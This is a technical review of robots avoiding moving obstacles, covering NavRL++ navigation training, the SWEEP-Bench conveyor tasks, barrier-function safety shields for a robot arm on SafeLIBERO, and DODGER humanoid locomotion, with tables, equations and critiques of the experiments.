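| NavRL | 85.5 | 52.2 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 76.9 | 38.4 |
| NavRL, improved training | 99.6 | 90.3 | 99.4 | 86.3 | 98.8 | 82.8 |
| Improved training and history | 99.8 | 86.5 | 99.8 | 81.1 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Improved training and fine-tuning | 66.4 | 89.0 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 82.8 |
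| NavRL++ (all three changes) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 99.9 | 88.3 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

NavRL++ almost never fails among still obstacles, but it fails in 16% of trials in the most crowded moving scene. Its training included scenes with as many moving obstacles, so lack of practice is probably not the cause. In some of the failures, the robot may have run out of time rather than collided. Still, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that collisions remain too common to ignore when many obstacles are moving.

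Adding moving obstacles also makes a scene more crowded, which could account for some of the loss. Starting from 300 still obstacles, NavRL++ loses almost nothing when 100 more are added, but 7.4 percentage points when 60 moving ones are added instead. The older NavRL loses 8.7 and 33.4 points, respectively. By this rough comparison from the table, each added moving obstacle does much more harm than each added still one.

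Xu and colleagues also lowered the robot's top speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s. Averaged over the three levels of crowding, its success rate barely changed among still obstacles but fell from 88.3% to 81.1% among moving ones. Slowing the robot down did not make it safer around moving obstacles because it could no longer outrun the fastest of them.

When the policy could choose a new velocity only twice a second instead of 50 times, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 96.5% among still obstacles and from 88.3% to 72.9% among moving ones. At the slower rate, an obstacle moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m between decisions.

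### Adding the obstacles gradually

A policy that starts in a very crowded scene may collide too early in each attempt to learn much about reaching the goal. Xu and colleagues therefore used a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult training stages. The first stage had 300 still and 60 moving obstacles, and the later stages had 350 and 80, 400 and 100, and 400 and 120.

After this main training, they fine-tuned the policy with noise, delays and missed detections, again starting with the easier scenes. In the main training, the curriculum raised overall success by only a little more than 1% over training without one. In the fine-tuning, it raised overall success by about 10% and success among moving obstacles by more than 15%.

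Adding a harder fifth stage to the main training, with 140 moving obstacles, slightly lowered success, as did the last two stages of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues left those stages out of the final version. Because the early stages add still and moving obstacles together, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of gradually increasing crowding from that of gradually adding motion.

### The same tasks with the belt stopped and running

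A cleaner way to measure the effect of motion is to train one copy of a model on a still version of a task and another on a moving version. *SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm beside a conveyor belt. The arm performs 80 tasks, such as picking up an object or placing one on a moving tray. Each task also has a version with the belt stopped.

After separate fine-tuning on the stopped-belt and moving-belt versions of the tasks, π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 86.9% of episodes with the belt stopped and 46.1% with it moving at 0.10 to 0.40 m/s. The success rate of Fast-WAM, a model built on a video generator, fell from 76.6% to 9.5%. The moving tasks were feasible, because a scripted controller with access to each object's position and velocity solved each task at least 80% of the time at four test speeds.

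For π0.5, 71% of the failures on the moving belt came from tasks it solved at least 80% of the time when the belt was stopped. The model could usually handle the object, so the failures were mostly due to the motion. But the copies trained with the belt stopped also had about 1.8 times as many training steps, because their demonstrations were longer. Honda and colleagues say this accounts for some of the performance gap.

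The objects on the belt are targets, so the arm has to meet them at the right place and time. A mobile robot avoiding a hazard can often leave extra room, so it doesn't need such exact timing. Both robots have to judge where a moving object is going, but because of this difference, the size of the arm's drop in performance on the belt is a poor guide to how many more collisions a mobile robot would have.

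### Returning to still obstacles

Training among moving obstacles at every stage did not stop NavRL++ from navigating well in trials with still ones. It reached its goal in at least 99.8% of those trials. In a second simulator, it succeeded in 99 or 100 of 100 trials, level with two conventional planners built for still scenes.

To reach a goal 48 m away, NavRL++ travelled 52.5 m on average, compared with 50.8 m and 51.6 m for the two planners, and its movements were less smooth. These differences may come from using a learned policy at all. Training a copy of NavRL++ on still obstacles alone would have tested this, but Xu and colleagues did not do so. The policy also trained with at least 300 still obstacles at every stage.

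However, the table shows that the version with fine-tuning but no history succeeded in only 66.4% of trials among 300 still obstacles, and in 89.0% when 60 moving ones were added. The same network had reached 99.6% in the still scene before fine-tuning, and the version with history did not have this problem. Xu and colleagues do not explain the result. A policy that does well among moving obstacles can evidently do much worse in an easier scene without them, so policies need testing in both.

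Earlier work gives only partial support. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (2021) reports that adding several moving obstacles to the training scenes raised success in new scenes. An agent trained this way won the interactive navigation event of the 2021 iGibson Challenge, a competition in simulated homes. *Air Learning* (2019), an early drone simulator, also compared policies with different training. But the weaker policy had trained without obstacles, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with moving obstacles works better than training with still ones.

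### Memory and velocity

Memory helps a navigation policy more when obstacles move predictably. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (2022), memory raised the success rate from 67% to 82% among moving walls but did not help among boxes that moved at random. A policy can use a steadily moving wall's past positions to predict where it will be next, but a box may turn at any moment.

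The obstacles in NavRL++ behave more like the boxes. They turn about once a second on average, which means much of a two-second history shows directions they are no longer moving in. The policy also receives their current velocity directly. Before fine-tuning, adding history made the robot's movements smoother but lowered its success rate among moving obstacles by 4 to 6 points.

History became useful after fine-tuning with simulated sensor faults. Among moving obstacles, the fine-tuned version with history did 1 to 4 points better than the one without. During fine-tuning, the simulator hid each detected moving obstacle from the policy 30% of the time, and the obstacle's earlier positions could help the policy allow for it while it was hidden. In a separate test, missed detections lowered success by over 5 points, more than any other single fault.

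A policy can also receive the necessary images and fail to use them. Honda and colleagues gave eight models two extra images, from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier. Three models improved by 10 to 40 points. The other five gained at most one point, and two of them lost more than five. Yet the images contained enough information to estimate the belt's speed. A small separate network could do so from two images 0.1 seconds apart, with an average error of 0.01 m/s.

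The three models that improved had all processed several images at a time in training before Honda and colleagues fine-tuned them. The models also differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Without a good estimate of speed, most of the models acted as if the belt were moving at an average speed. Honda and colleagues examined the failures of six such models by hand. In 48% of all episodes at 0.10 m/s, the arm acted before the object arrived, and in 69% of those at 0.40 m/s, it acted after the object had passed. A mobile robot that made the same error would time its crossing for a cart moving at average speed, and could drive into the path of a faster one.

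All four models that Honda and colleagues tested scored 12 to 34 points higher when given the belt's speed as a number. Most of that gain remained when the models used an estimate from the camera images instead. On a real conveyor, π0.5 scored 31 out of 100 without the speed, 80 with it, and 66 with the estimate.

Training at one speed was also of limited use at another. Honda and colleagues trained four models separately on slow, medium and fast belts. Each did best within its training range, and outside that range it did worse than a copy trained on all speeds. At 0.40 m/s, π0.5 succeeded in 39% of episodes after training only on fast belts and in 19% after training on the full range. That advantage is limited in practice because a robot cannot control how fast the traffic around it moves.

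A speed that changes during an episode is even harder to handle. Honda and colleagues trained π0.5 on belts that sped up or slowed down, and its success rate was 31 points lower on an accelerating belt than on a steady one. Part of the drop arose because the arm met objects while the accelerating belt was still moving slowly, but about 13 points remained after they allowed for this.

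## A robot arm avoiding an object that moves through its workspace

On the conveyor belt, the arm had to handle the moving object. An arm in a kitchen or workshop also has to reach past objects that aren't part of its task, and some of those may be moving. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a shield to a trained arm policy without retraining it, and tested it with such an object at rest and in motion. The policy is a version of π0.5, the vision-language-action model that was also used on the conveyor belt. It issues ten commands at a time, each a small movement of the gripper, and the arm carries out 20 commands a second.

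### From a camera image to a corrected command

Before the arm moves, a vision-language model identifies the hazard, for example a milk carton, from the task instruction and a camera image. A separate detector finds that object in each camera view. The software then uses depth readings to turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space, discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.

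Five more ellipsoids cover part of the arm, three along the forearm and two on the gripper and wrist. The elbow and upper arm have none, and the shield does not model the object in the gripper.

For each arm ellipsoid *k*, the shield places a plane that touches the ellipsoid on the side facing the hazard. The barrier function $h_k$ is the distance from that plane to the hazard's ellipsoid, and it is positive when the plane separates the two. The policy proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$, made up of a velocity and a rotation rate for the gripper. The shield replaces it with the solution of a quadratic program, an optimization problem that an ordinary processor solves here in about 2 ms. Slightly simplified, the program is

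$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_k(u)+\alpha h_k\ge 0,\qquad k=1,\dots,5 .$$

The shield therefore executes the permitted command closest to the policy's output. A permitted command must satisfy the usual barrier condition for each arm ellipsoid. With α at 10 per second, an ellipsoid 20 mm from the hazard may approach it at up to 200 mm/s. If the policy's command would exceed that limit, the program slows the approach and changes the rest of the motion as little as possible. The shield corrected about a quarter of all commands.

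If the hazard moves, the shield keeps the ellipsoid's size and orientation and shifts only its centre. It tracks the hazard with optical flow, which follows small patches of an image from one frame to the next. The tracker picks a grid of points on the hazard, measures how far each has moved in the image since the start, and takes the median. It converts that shift into a position in space by assuming that the hazard stays at its original height. It repeats the measurement every fifth control step, or four times a second. If the result looks implausible, the tracker leaves the ellipsoid where it was and searches nearby for the hazard.

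### Six kinds of motion

The test scenes come from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues built by adding obstacles to existing tabletop tasks (*VLSA*, 2025). Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Hu and colleagues also built AEGIS, the shield that Agarwal and Raghunathan extended. AEGIS uses a single ellipsoid to guard only the end of the arm, and it locates the hazard only once, at the start of the episode.

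Agarwal and Raghunathan tested each method under six conditions. In three, the hazard moves 50, 150 or 300 mm away at 50 mm/s and stops. In two others, it moves at the same speed, either back and forth over 300 mm or in a circle with a radius of 25 mm. In the sixth, it stays still. The hazard's path is scripted and does not depend on the arm. They ran each method for 624 episodes per condition, from 48 starting states in each of 13 scenes.

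Besides AEGIS, they tested OSCBF, a shield that Morton and Pavone designed in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025). It covers the arm with 21 spheres and corrects the joint torques. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the unshielded policy's collisions that the five-ellipsoid shield removed.

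| Hazard's motion | No shield | AEGIS | OSCBF | Five-ellipsoid shield | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49 | 22.76 | 57.85 | 21.15 | 75% |
| 50 mm away | 72.76 | 42.47 | 57.69 | 25.32 | 65% |
| 150 mm away | 53.04 | 40.22 | 41.83 | 24.52 | 54% |
| 300 mm away | 45.99 | 29.17 | 31.73 | 22.44 | 51% |
| Circle, 25 mm radius | 78.85 | 38.14 | 59.94 | 33.65 | 57% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62 | 41.67 | 44.71 | 36.54 | 39% |
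| Mean | 65.62 | 35.74 | 48.96 | 27.27 | 58% |

On average, the shield cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. The arm completed its task without a collision in 50.43% of episodes, up from 29.35%. Overall task success hardly changed, from 62.93% without the shield to 61.38% with it.

The average stayed steady, but the way the arm failed changed. In the original SafeLIBERO scenes, where nothing moves by itself, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% when the shield guarded all five ellipsoids. Hu and colleagues had seen a likely cause with AEGIS. Corrections can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy may behave erratically there.

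The shields' ranking depends partly on how much room each leaves around the arm and the hazard. OSCBF's spheres around the arm do not reach the open fingertips, and Agarwal and Raghunathan ran OSCBF without tuning it. When they enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a closely fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%. The lower rate is not reliably different from that of their own shield.

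### A collision of one millimetre

These collision rates count disturbances of the hazard, whether or not the arm touched it. The benchmark adds up the hazard's displacement along the three axes and records a collision if the sum exceeds 1 mm at any time, so a displacement of 0.4 mm along each axis is a collision. If the hazard is moving, the benchmark measures displacement from its scripted position, so the scripted motion does not count.

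Agarwal and Raghunathan also counted only the collisions in which the simulator recorded contact between the arm and the hazard. On this count, the average collision rate falls to 53.85% without a shield, 13.17% with it, 23.61% with AEGIS and 31.86% with OSCBF. The methods rank in the same order, but the shield looks better because it prevents contact more often than it prevents slight disturbances.

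Recorded contacts are also an imperfect measure, because the simulator calculates contact from simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SafeLIBERO, the visible objects actually overlapped in 89% of the unshielded policy's collisions but only 41% of those with the paper's own shield. Counting every recorded contact as a collision can therefore understate how much a shield helps.

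In the original SafeLIBERO scenes, the unshielded arm typically pushed the hazard 148 mm. With five ellipsoids guarded, the remaining disturbances were also less severe, with a median of 32.5 mm.

### Hazards that leave and hazards that approach

Without a shield, the policy hit the stationary hazard in 83.49% of episodes and the one that moved 300 mm away in 45.99%, so moving hazards are not always harder to avoid. This is probably because SafeLIBERO starts obstacles near the target or across the arm's path, where a hazard that moves away also clears the way. The policy has fewer collisions the further the hazard moves. The circling hazard stays close to where it started, and the policy hits it almost as often as the stationary one.

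Motion makes a hazard harder to avoid when it brings the hazard into the arm's path. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, trained an arm with constrained reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation with an obstacle that moved towards the middle of the arm's route. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it collided in 6% of 50 trials when the obstacle approached at 0.2 m/s and in 36% at 0.4 m/s. A conventional planner that knew the obstacle's true position and shape had collision rates of 0%, 6% and 56% in the same three conditions, so poor perception cannot fully explain the collisions.

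The collision rate without the shield therefore depends on how often the hazard is in the way as well as how hard it is to avoid. The last column of the table shows the shield's effect more clearly. The shield removed three quarters of collisions with the stationary hazard, about half of those with the hazard that moved 300 mm away, and 39% of those with the shuttling one. The arm hit the stationary hazard most often without the shield, but with the shield it hit the shuttling and circling hazards more often than the stationary one. The circling hazard was tested in a partly different set of scenes, so its figures are less directly comparable.

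### Stale estimates

To find out how much of this loss came from outdated information, Agarwal and Raghunathan varied the information the shield had about the hazard in the 300 mm condition.

| Shield's estimate of the hazard | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 45.99% | 67.63% | 42.15% |
| Frozen at the start | 30.29% | 58.81% | 45.51% |
| Detected and fitted again at intervals | 30.13% | 58.97% | 45.83% |
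| Tracked by optical flow | 22.44% | 64.58% | 56.41% |
| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% | 68.59% | 60.90% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% | 65.87% | 60.10% |

The result with a frozen estimate is about 12 percentage points worse than with perfect information, and tracking recovers about 8 of those points. The frozen version also used a different text description of the hazard, which could have affected detection. In a separate comparison that used the same description throughout, the result with tracking was 22.76% to 24.84%, depending on how often it updated, so most of the gain remains.

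The frozen estimate also had the lowest task success, possibly because the arm was making detours around a place the hazard had left.

Detecting the hazard again did not help, because the software accepted a new fit only if it lay within 50 mm of the last accepted one. This rule was meant to keep the software from switching to another object, but it also rejected correct detections of a hazard that had moved further than that. In 440 of the 624 episodes, the software accepted no updates.

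When the hazard is still, tracking has nothing to correct. In the original SafeLIBERO scenes, the shielded arm collided in 25.19% of episodes with a frozen estimate and 27.00% with tracking. Repeated fitting raised collisions with the stationary hazard by 8.81 points because the fitted shape varied from one attempt to the next.

How quickly an estimate becomes useless depends on where the hazard goes. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a moving obstacle to SafeLIBERO that travels between two points in 1.5 seconds and then stops. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of episodes without a shield, 71% with a frozen estimate and 27% with an estimate updated at every step. The updated shield also treated more objects as obstacles, so tracking may not explain the whole improvement. The frozen shield barely reduced collisions, although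 the same design had held them to about 21% among still obstacles. Park and colleagues describe the movement they chose as adversarial. An obstacle that stops in the arm's way remains a danger, while the frozen shield keeps the arm away from the place the obstacle left. In the 300 mm condition the shield also keeps the arm away from an empty place, but the hazard is usually out of reach by then.

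Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how much of the shield's collision reduction remained when they introduced position errors into the original SafeLIBERO scenes. When they displaced only the shield's ellipsoid, 92.0% of the reduction remained at 25 mm and 72.6% at 50 mm. When they moved the hazard away from a frozen ellipsoid, 82.1% remained at 25 mm and 27.6% at 50 mm. A hazard travelling at 50 mm/s covers 50 mm in one second.

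The tracker can still update slowly. In the 300 mm condition, the collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% whether the tracker updated 20 times a second or once a second. It rose to 28.37% with an update every two seconds and to 29.97% with one every four, about the same as never updating. An obstacle moving at 1.5 m/s, the top speed in NavRL++, would travel 1.5 m between one-second updates, so updating this slowly works only for slow objects.

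The tracked centre was about 49 mm off at every update rate from once to 20 times a second, so delay is not the main source of error and updating more often does not help. The error was still 37.3 mm when using the hazard's true motion, which suggests that most of the error came from the initial fit.

### What remains with perfect information

The arm still collided in 18.43% of episodes when the shield had the hazard's exact shape and motion, possibly because the shield did not cover enough of the arm. In the original SafeLIBERO scenes, again with exact information, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the collision rate from 21.94% to 14.44%.

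The object in the gripper may matter even more. Wilkinson and colleagues tested a shield that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It avoided collisions in 91.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes, but in only 76.7% when it did not cover the held object. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) also protect both in *WBAG*, and report no collision with any monitored object in 97.38% of episodes. However, the arm completed its task safely in only 59.38% of episodes, and the shield reconstructs the scene only once, at the start. None of the obstacles in these SafeLIBERO tests move by themselves, so some of the collisions around moving hazards probably have causes other than motion.

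### Why the guarantee stops at fixed hazards

The barrier condition guarantees that the arm and the hazard stay apart if the hazard is fixed, the shield knows all shapes and positions exactly, the arm starts in a safe state, and the program always has a solution that the arm can execute continuously. For moving hazards, Agarwal and Raghunathan report fewer collisions in experiments but give no guarantee.

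One reason is that their program leaves out the term for the hazard's velocity. If the hazard heads straight for the arm at speed *V* and everything else in the model is exact, the program ensures only that

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h-V .$$

The right-hand side reaches zero only at $h=-V/\alpha$, so the two ellipsoids can overlap by up to *V*/α. At that depth, the program makes the arm retreat as fast as the hazard advances. With *V* = 50 mm/s and α = 10 per second, the overlap is at most 5 mm, and the spare room inside the ellipsoids may be enough to cover it. With the same α, a person's hand moving at 1 m/s could produce an overlap of up to 100 mm.

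The quarter-second between updates adds to the error. The benchmark's hazard moves 12.5 mm in that time, but a hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 250 mm. At the benchmark's speed, the errors from this delay and from the missing velocity term are both smaller than the tracker's error of about 49 mm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the shield would perform around fast hazards, where the missing velocity term would matter much more.

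The program may also have no solution, for instance if moving the forearm away from the hazard would drive the gripper into it. The shield then executes the policy's original command without correcting it. Park and colleagues make the arm stop instead. Morton and Pavone let their program violate constraints at a high penalty, and accept that this enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it.

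Wilkinson and colleagues include the missing term. They recalculate the barrier function 40 times a second using data from depth cameras and laser scanners. In one continuous demonstration on a real arm, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm twice moved a banana to a bowl, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. Their guarantee still depends on the sensors never underestimating an obstacle's extent. A fast obstacle can also move too quickly for the updates to track, or require the arm to move faster than it can.

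### A trial on a physical arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried their shield on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. The arm performed four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. It touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. If the shield had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This assumes the episodes were independent and equally difficult, which is doubtful because a person moving the hazard by hand cannot repeat the same path exactly. The arm completed the placement in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without it, but there were too few episodes to tell whether the shield made the task harder.

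## A humanoid robot trained with a constraint on relative velocity

The arm's shield corrected commands while the arm was running, and its calculation left out the hazard's velocity. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a humanoid robot with a barrier function built on relative velocity. After training, the robot walked among people without the barrier function.

One reason for switching it off is that the barrier models the robot as a disc that slides across the floor and turns. The real robot, a Unitree G1, walks on two legs and follows commands imperfectly, so a correction that would keep the disc safe may not work for it.

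The policy receives the relative position and velocity of up to ten obstacles within 5 m. Ten times a second, it outputs a forward acceleration, a sideways acceleration and a turning rate. A second network, trained beforehand and left unchanged, turns the resulting velocity commands into leg movements.

### Three barriers

The simplest barrier depends only on distance: $h=p^2-r^2$, where *p* is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and *r* is the sum of their radii. When a robot controls its acceleration, the basic barrier condition places no limit on the command, because acceleration affects the distance only after it has changed the velocity. Engineers therefore use a similar condition on the second derivative of *h*, which does depend on acceleration.

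A collision-cone barrier uses the robot's velocity relative to the obstacle. If both keep their present velocities, they will collide only if the relative velocity points into a cone around the line between them, with a half-angle of arcsin(*r*/*p*). The barrier is non-negative outside the cone, and acceleration affects it immediately. But it does not account for approach speed, so a robot 5 m from an obstacle is not allowed to head straight for it even at 0.1 m/s. In a crowd, the cones of several obstacles can cover every direction.

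Park, Kim and Panagou (2025), in *Beyond Collision Cones*, designed the barrier that DODGER uses. Let *c* be the speed at which robot and obstacle approach each other, *s* their relative speed sideways, and *w* their total relative speed, $\sqrt{c^2+s^2}$. With $d=\sqrt{p^2-r^2}$, which is zero at contact, the barrier is

$$h=-c+k_\lambda\,\frac{d}{w}\,s^2+k_\mu\,d .$$

For given values of *d* and *w*, the boundary *h* = 0 is a parabola in the plane of *c* and *s*. The last term permits some head-on approach, at a speed that increases with distance. The middle term permits more if the two are also moving sideways past each other.

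Park, Kim and Panagou set $k_\lambda$ to 0.144 and $k_\mu$ to 0.505 for a small car-like robot. If *r* is 1 m, the robot may approach an obstacle head-on at up to 2.5 m/s from 5 m away, and at up to 0.87 m/s from 2 m away. At 2 m, approaching at 1 m/s is therefore too fast if the robot is heading straight for the obstacle, but acceptable if it is also moving sideways at 1 m/s, because *h* is then about 0.05.

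The cone can also be the more permissive of the two. With a sideways speed of 0.6 m/s in the same example, the robot would pass the obstacle with about 3 cm to spare. The cone permits this motion, but the parabola forbids it because *h* is about −0.05.

Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), in *SC3BF*, tested both barriers as shields for a simulated car-like robot among obstacles moving at up to 1.2 m/s. With the parabola, the robot reached its goal in 84% of runs among 20 obstacles, 48% among 50 and 17% among 100. With the cone, it reached its goal in 22%, 6% and 0% of runs. Their own barrier keeps the cone but allows an approach speed that grows with distance and with the robot's own speed, and the robot succeeded in 92%, 67% and 27% of runs. The parabola's advantage over the cone therefore probably comes from permitting slow approaches rather than from its shape.

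### Which action to execute during training

DODGER builds on a method for stationary obstacles from *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). During training, a shield corrects each unsafe action and the simulator executes the corrected one. The policy also receives a penalty whenever it needs correcting, so that it learns to act safely without the shield.

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, using a simple simulated robot in 1,000 scenes with stationary obstacles. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the robot reached its goal.

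| Training | With shield at run time | Without shield at run time |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or barrier penalty | not reported | 51.4 |
| Shield only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Barrier penalty only | not reported | 91.9 |
| Shield and barrier penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The policy trained with only a shield did worse without it than a policy trained with no protection. Its unsafe proposals had rarely led to a collision, so training did little to discourage them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of this kind of reliance on a shield. The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement in tests without a shield, since the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% could easily be chance.

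DODGER still calculates the corrected action, using a quadratic program like the one in the arm's shield. But the simulator executes the policy's original action, and the correction serves only as a learning signal. If the policy steers the robot into an obstacle, the robot collides with it, so this training has to take place in simulation.

Other researchers defend executing the corrected action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that doing so need not reduce the policy's final performance, as long as the same shield stays on at run time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026) both keep the shield on. A policy can rely on its shield with little harm if the shield always stays on, so the case for DODGER's approach depends on wanting to run the robot without one.

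### The reward and the termination factor

| Event or quantity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each metre closer to the goal | +60 |
| Each radian turned towards the required final heading, less when far from the goal | +10 |
| Reaching the goal | +20 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −55 |
| Leaving the permitted area | −100 |
| Running out of time | −15 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Abrupt change of command | −0.02 × squared change |
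| Difference from the corrected action | between 0 and −100 per step |

The last term is $100\,(e^{-\lVert u-u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/0.25}-1)$, where *u* is the policy's action and $u_{\text{safe}}$ the corrected one. The robot loses about 4 points if the two differ by 0.1 m/s² and about 63 if they differ by 0.5 m/s². The larger loss exceeds the penalty for a collision, although a collision also ends the episode, so the robot can earn no further reward. The barrier therefore penalizes the robot heavily well before it touches anything.

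DODGER also reduces the positive rewards when an action breaks the barrier condition or exceeds a command limit. The reduction is

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_{\max}\,\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i}{C_i},\,1\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the size of violation *i*, zero if there is none, and $C_i$ is a running estimate of the largest violation of that kind. The limit $p_{\max}$ rises to 0.25 during training. The learning target for positive rewards is then

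$$(1-\delta)\,\big(R^{+}+\gamma V^{+}\big),$$

where $R^{+}$ is the positive reward from the present step and $V^{+}$ the estimate of positive rewards still to come. An action with the largest violation loses a quarter of both, as if there were a 25% chance that the episode had ended there. The episode actually continues, so the policy can also learn how to recover.

Multiplying every reward by 1 − δ would also shrink penalties. At δ = 0.25, an unsafe action would reduce the collision penalty from 55 points to 41. Park and colleagues avoid this by estimating positive and negative rewards separately and reducing only the positive ones. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) instead treats barrier violations as costs in a constrained Markov decision process.

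### Training among 20 moving obstacles

Park and colleagues used a curriculum that ended with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s, and later repeated the training with speeds up to 0.8 m/s. They counted a policy as converged when its average success rate over three consecutive evaluations reached 95%. To succeed, the robot had to reach its goal, face the right way and almost stop.

They compared DODGER with two versions of CBF-RL. One adds up the barrier penalties for all detected obstacles, and the other counts only the penalty for the most critical one.

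| Method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | Converged after 114 million steps | Converged after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL, most critical obstacle | Converged after 277 million steps | Not converged after 1,200 million; 88.5% success |
| CBF-RL, all obstacles | Not converged after 600 million steps; 72.3% success | Not converged after 1,200 million; 0.4% success |

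Raising the obstacles' top speed by a third made DODGER's training nearly five times as long.

Park and colleagues attribute DODGER's advantage to executing the policy's own actions, but the comparison does not isolate that choice because DODGER also has the termination factor and the separate reward estimates. The two versions of CBF-RL both execute corrected actions, yet their results differ enormously, so the form of the penalty also matters a great deal. Comparing DODGER with a version of itself that executed corrected actions would have been a cleaner test. Park and colleagues also report only one result per method here, with no measure of variation between training runs.

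A smaller experiment supports their explanation more directly. A simulated car moved at a constant 1 m/s past one still obstacle and could only steer. Park and colleagues used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to calculate which states were unsafe according to the barrier, then compared them with the states given low values by each method's reward estimate. DODGER's low-value states covered 94.7% of the unsafe region, compared with 71.2% for CBF-RL. DODGER also had fewer false alarms. Because the obstacle did not move, the experiment cannot show whether executing the policy's own actions matters more when hazards move.

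They also trained DODGER with the other barriers, again with obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. The last column shows how often the policy commanded a turn at 90% or more of the maximum rate.

| Barrier | Training | Near-maximum turns |
|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | Converged after 114 million steps | 5% |
| Distance | Converged after 166 million steps | 87% |
| Distance, with a penalty on turning | Converged after 154 million steps | 62% |
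| Collision cone | Not converged after 600 million steps | not reported |

The collision-cone policy reached its goal in 23% of episodes, collided in 1%, and ran out of time in 76%. It was safe mainly because it was too cautious to finish the task.

The distance barrier worked, but the robot turned almost constantly. Park and colleagues point out that when the robot is moving straight towards an obstacle, a small turn has no immediate effect on the distance condition, so the condition gives the policy no guidance on which way to turn. According to their formulas, the parabolic barrier has the same weakness when the obstacle is still, but not when it is crossing the robot's path. This may partly explain why the parabolic barrier works better among moving obstacles.

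### Five pedestrians

Park and colleagues then used a real G1 to test the policy trained with obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s. The robot used laser scans to detect five people walking around it and reached its goal without a collision.

The parabolic barrier, calculated only to monitor the robot, fell below zero three times. The first time, the software had merged two people standing close together into one obstacle, and changes in its estimate of that obstacle's size produced a false reading of motion. The second time, it measured one pedestrian at 0.895 m/s, faster than any obstacle in training. The third time, when the barrier reached its lowest value, the software had separated the first two people and briefly registered one of them as approaching the robot, though that person was almost still.

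*h* can be negative without contact. With the gains in the earlier example, a head-on approach at 1 m/s from 2 m away gives *h* ≈ −0.13 with a metre of free space remaining. In the trial, the estimated outlines of the robot and the pedestrians never overlapped.

The trial shows that the policy can cope with some perception errors, but it is a single run. Pedestrians can also step aside, so some of the avoidance may not be due to the robot. The speeds were also low compared with the usual adult walking speed of about 1.3 m/s.

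### Safety without a run-time guarantee

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), by a co-author of both *DODGER* and *Beyond Collision Cones*, distinguishes safe systems from those that are only *safety-informed*. A safe system provably stays within a set of safe states. A policy that is only penalized for breaking the barrier condition is safety-informed, because it can still choose an unsafe action. By this definition DODGER is safety-informed, and its 95% threshold for convergence allows one episode in twenty to fail.

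Adding the barrier back as a shield would not by itself guarantee safety. Kim calls a barrier function a *candidate* until someone has proved that the robot can always satisfy the function's condition within its physical limits. In one of his simulations, a robot with limited acceleration moved among ten stationary obstacles. The constant α set how quickly the robot could approach the boundary. The robot had no collisions when α was 2, but it collided in 50% to 82% of runs when α was 5, depending on its top speed.

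Park, Kim and Panagou proved that their barrier is valid for a car-like robot facing one obstacle that moves at a constant velocity. The proof assumes that the robot always stays above a minimum speed and keeps some clearance from the obstacle. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu note that the controller enforces neither condition. DODGER's robot can step sideways, must nearly stop at its goal, and faces up to ten obstacles at once. Park and colleagues do not extend the proof to this case.

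The constant-velocity assumption would weaken even a valid barrier when the robot moves among people. Kim treats an obstacle's motion as drift that the robot cannot control, so any guarantee must assume a limit on that motion. A pedestrian who suddenly turns can make a safe state unsafe before the robot acts. The constant-velocity barrier that Sah and colleagues tested often failed in this way around turning obstacles.

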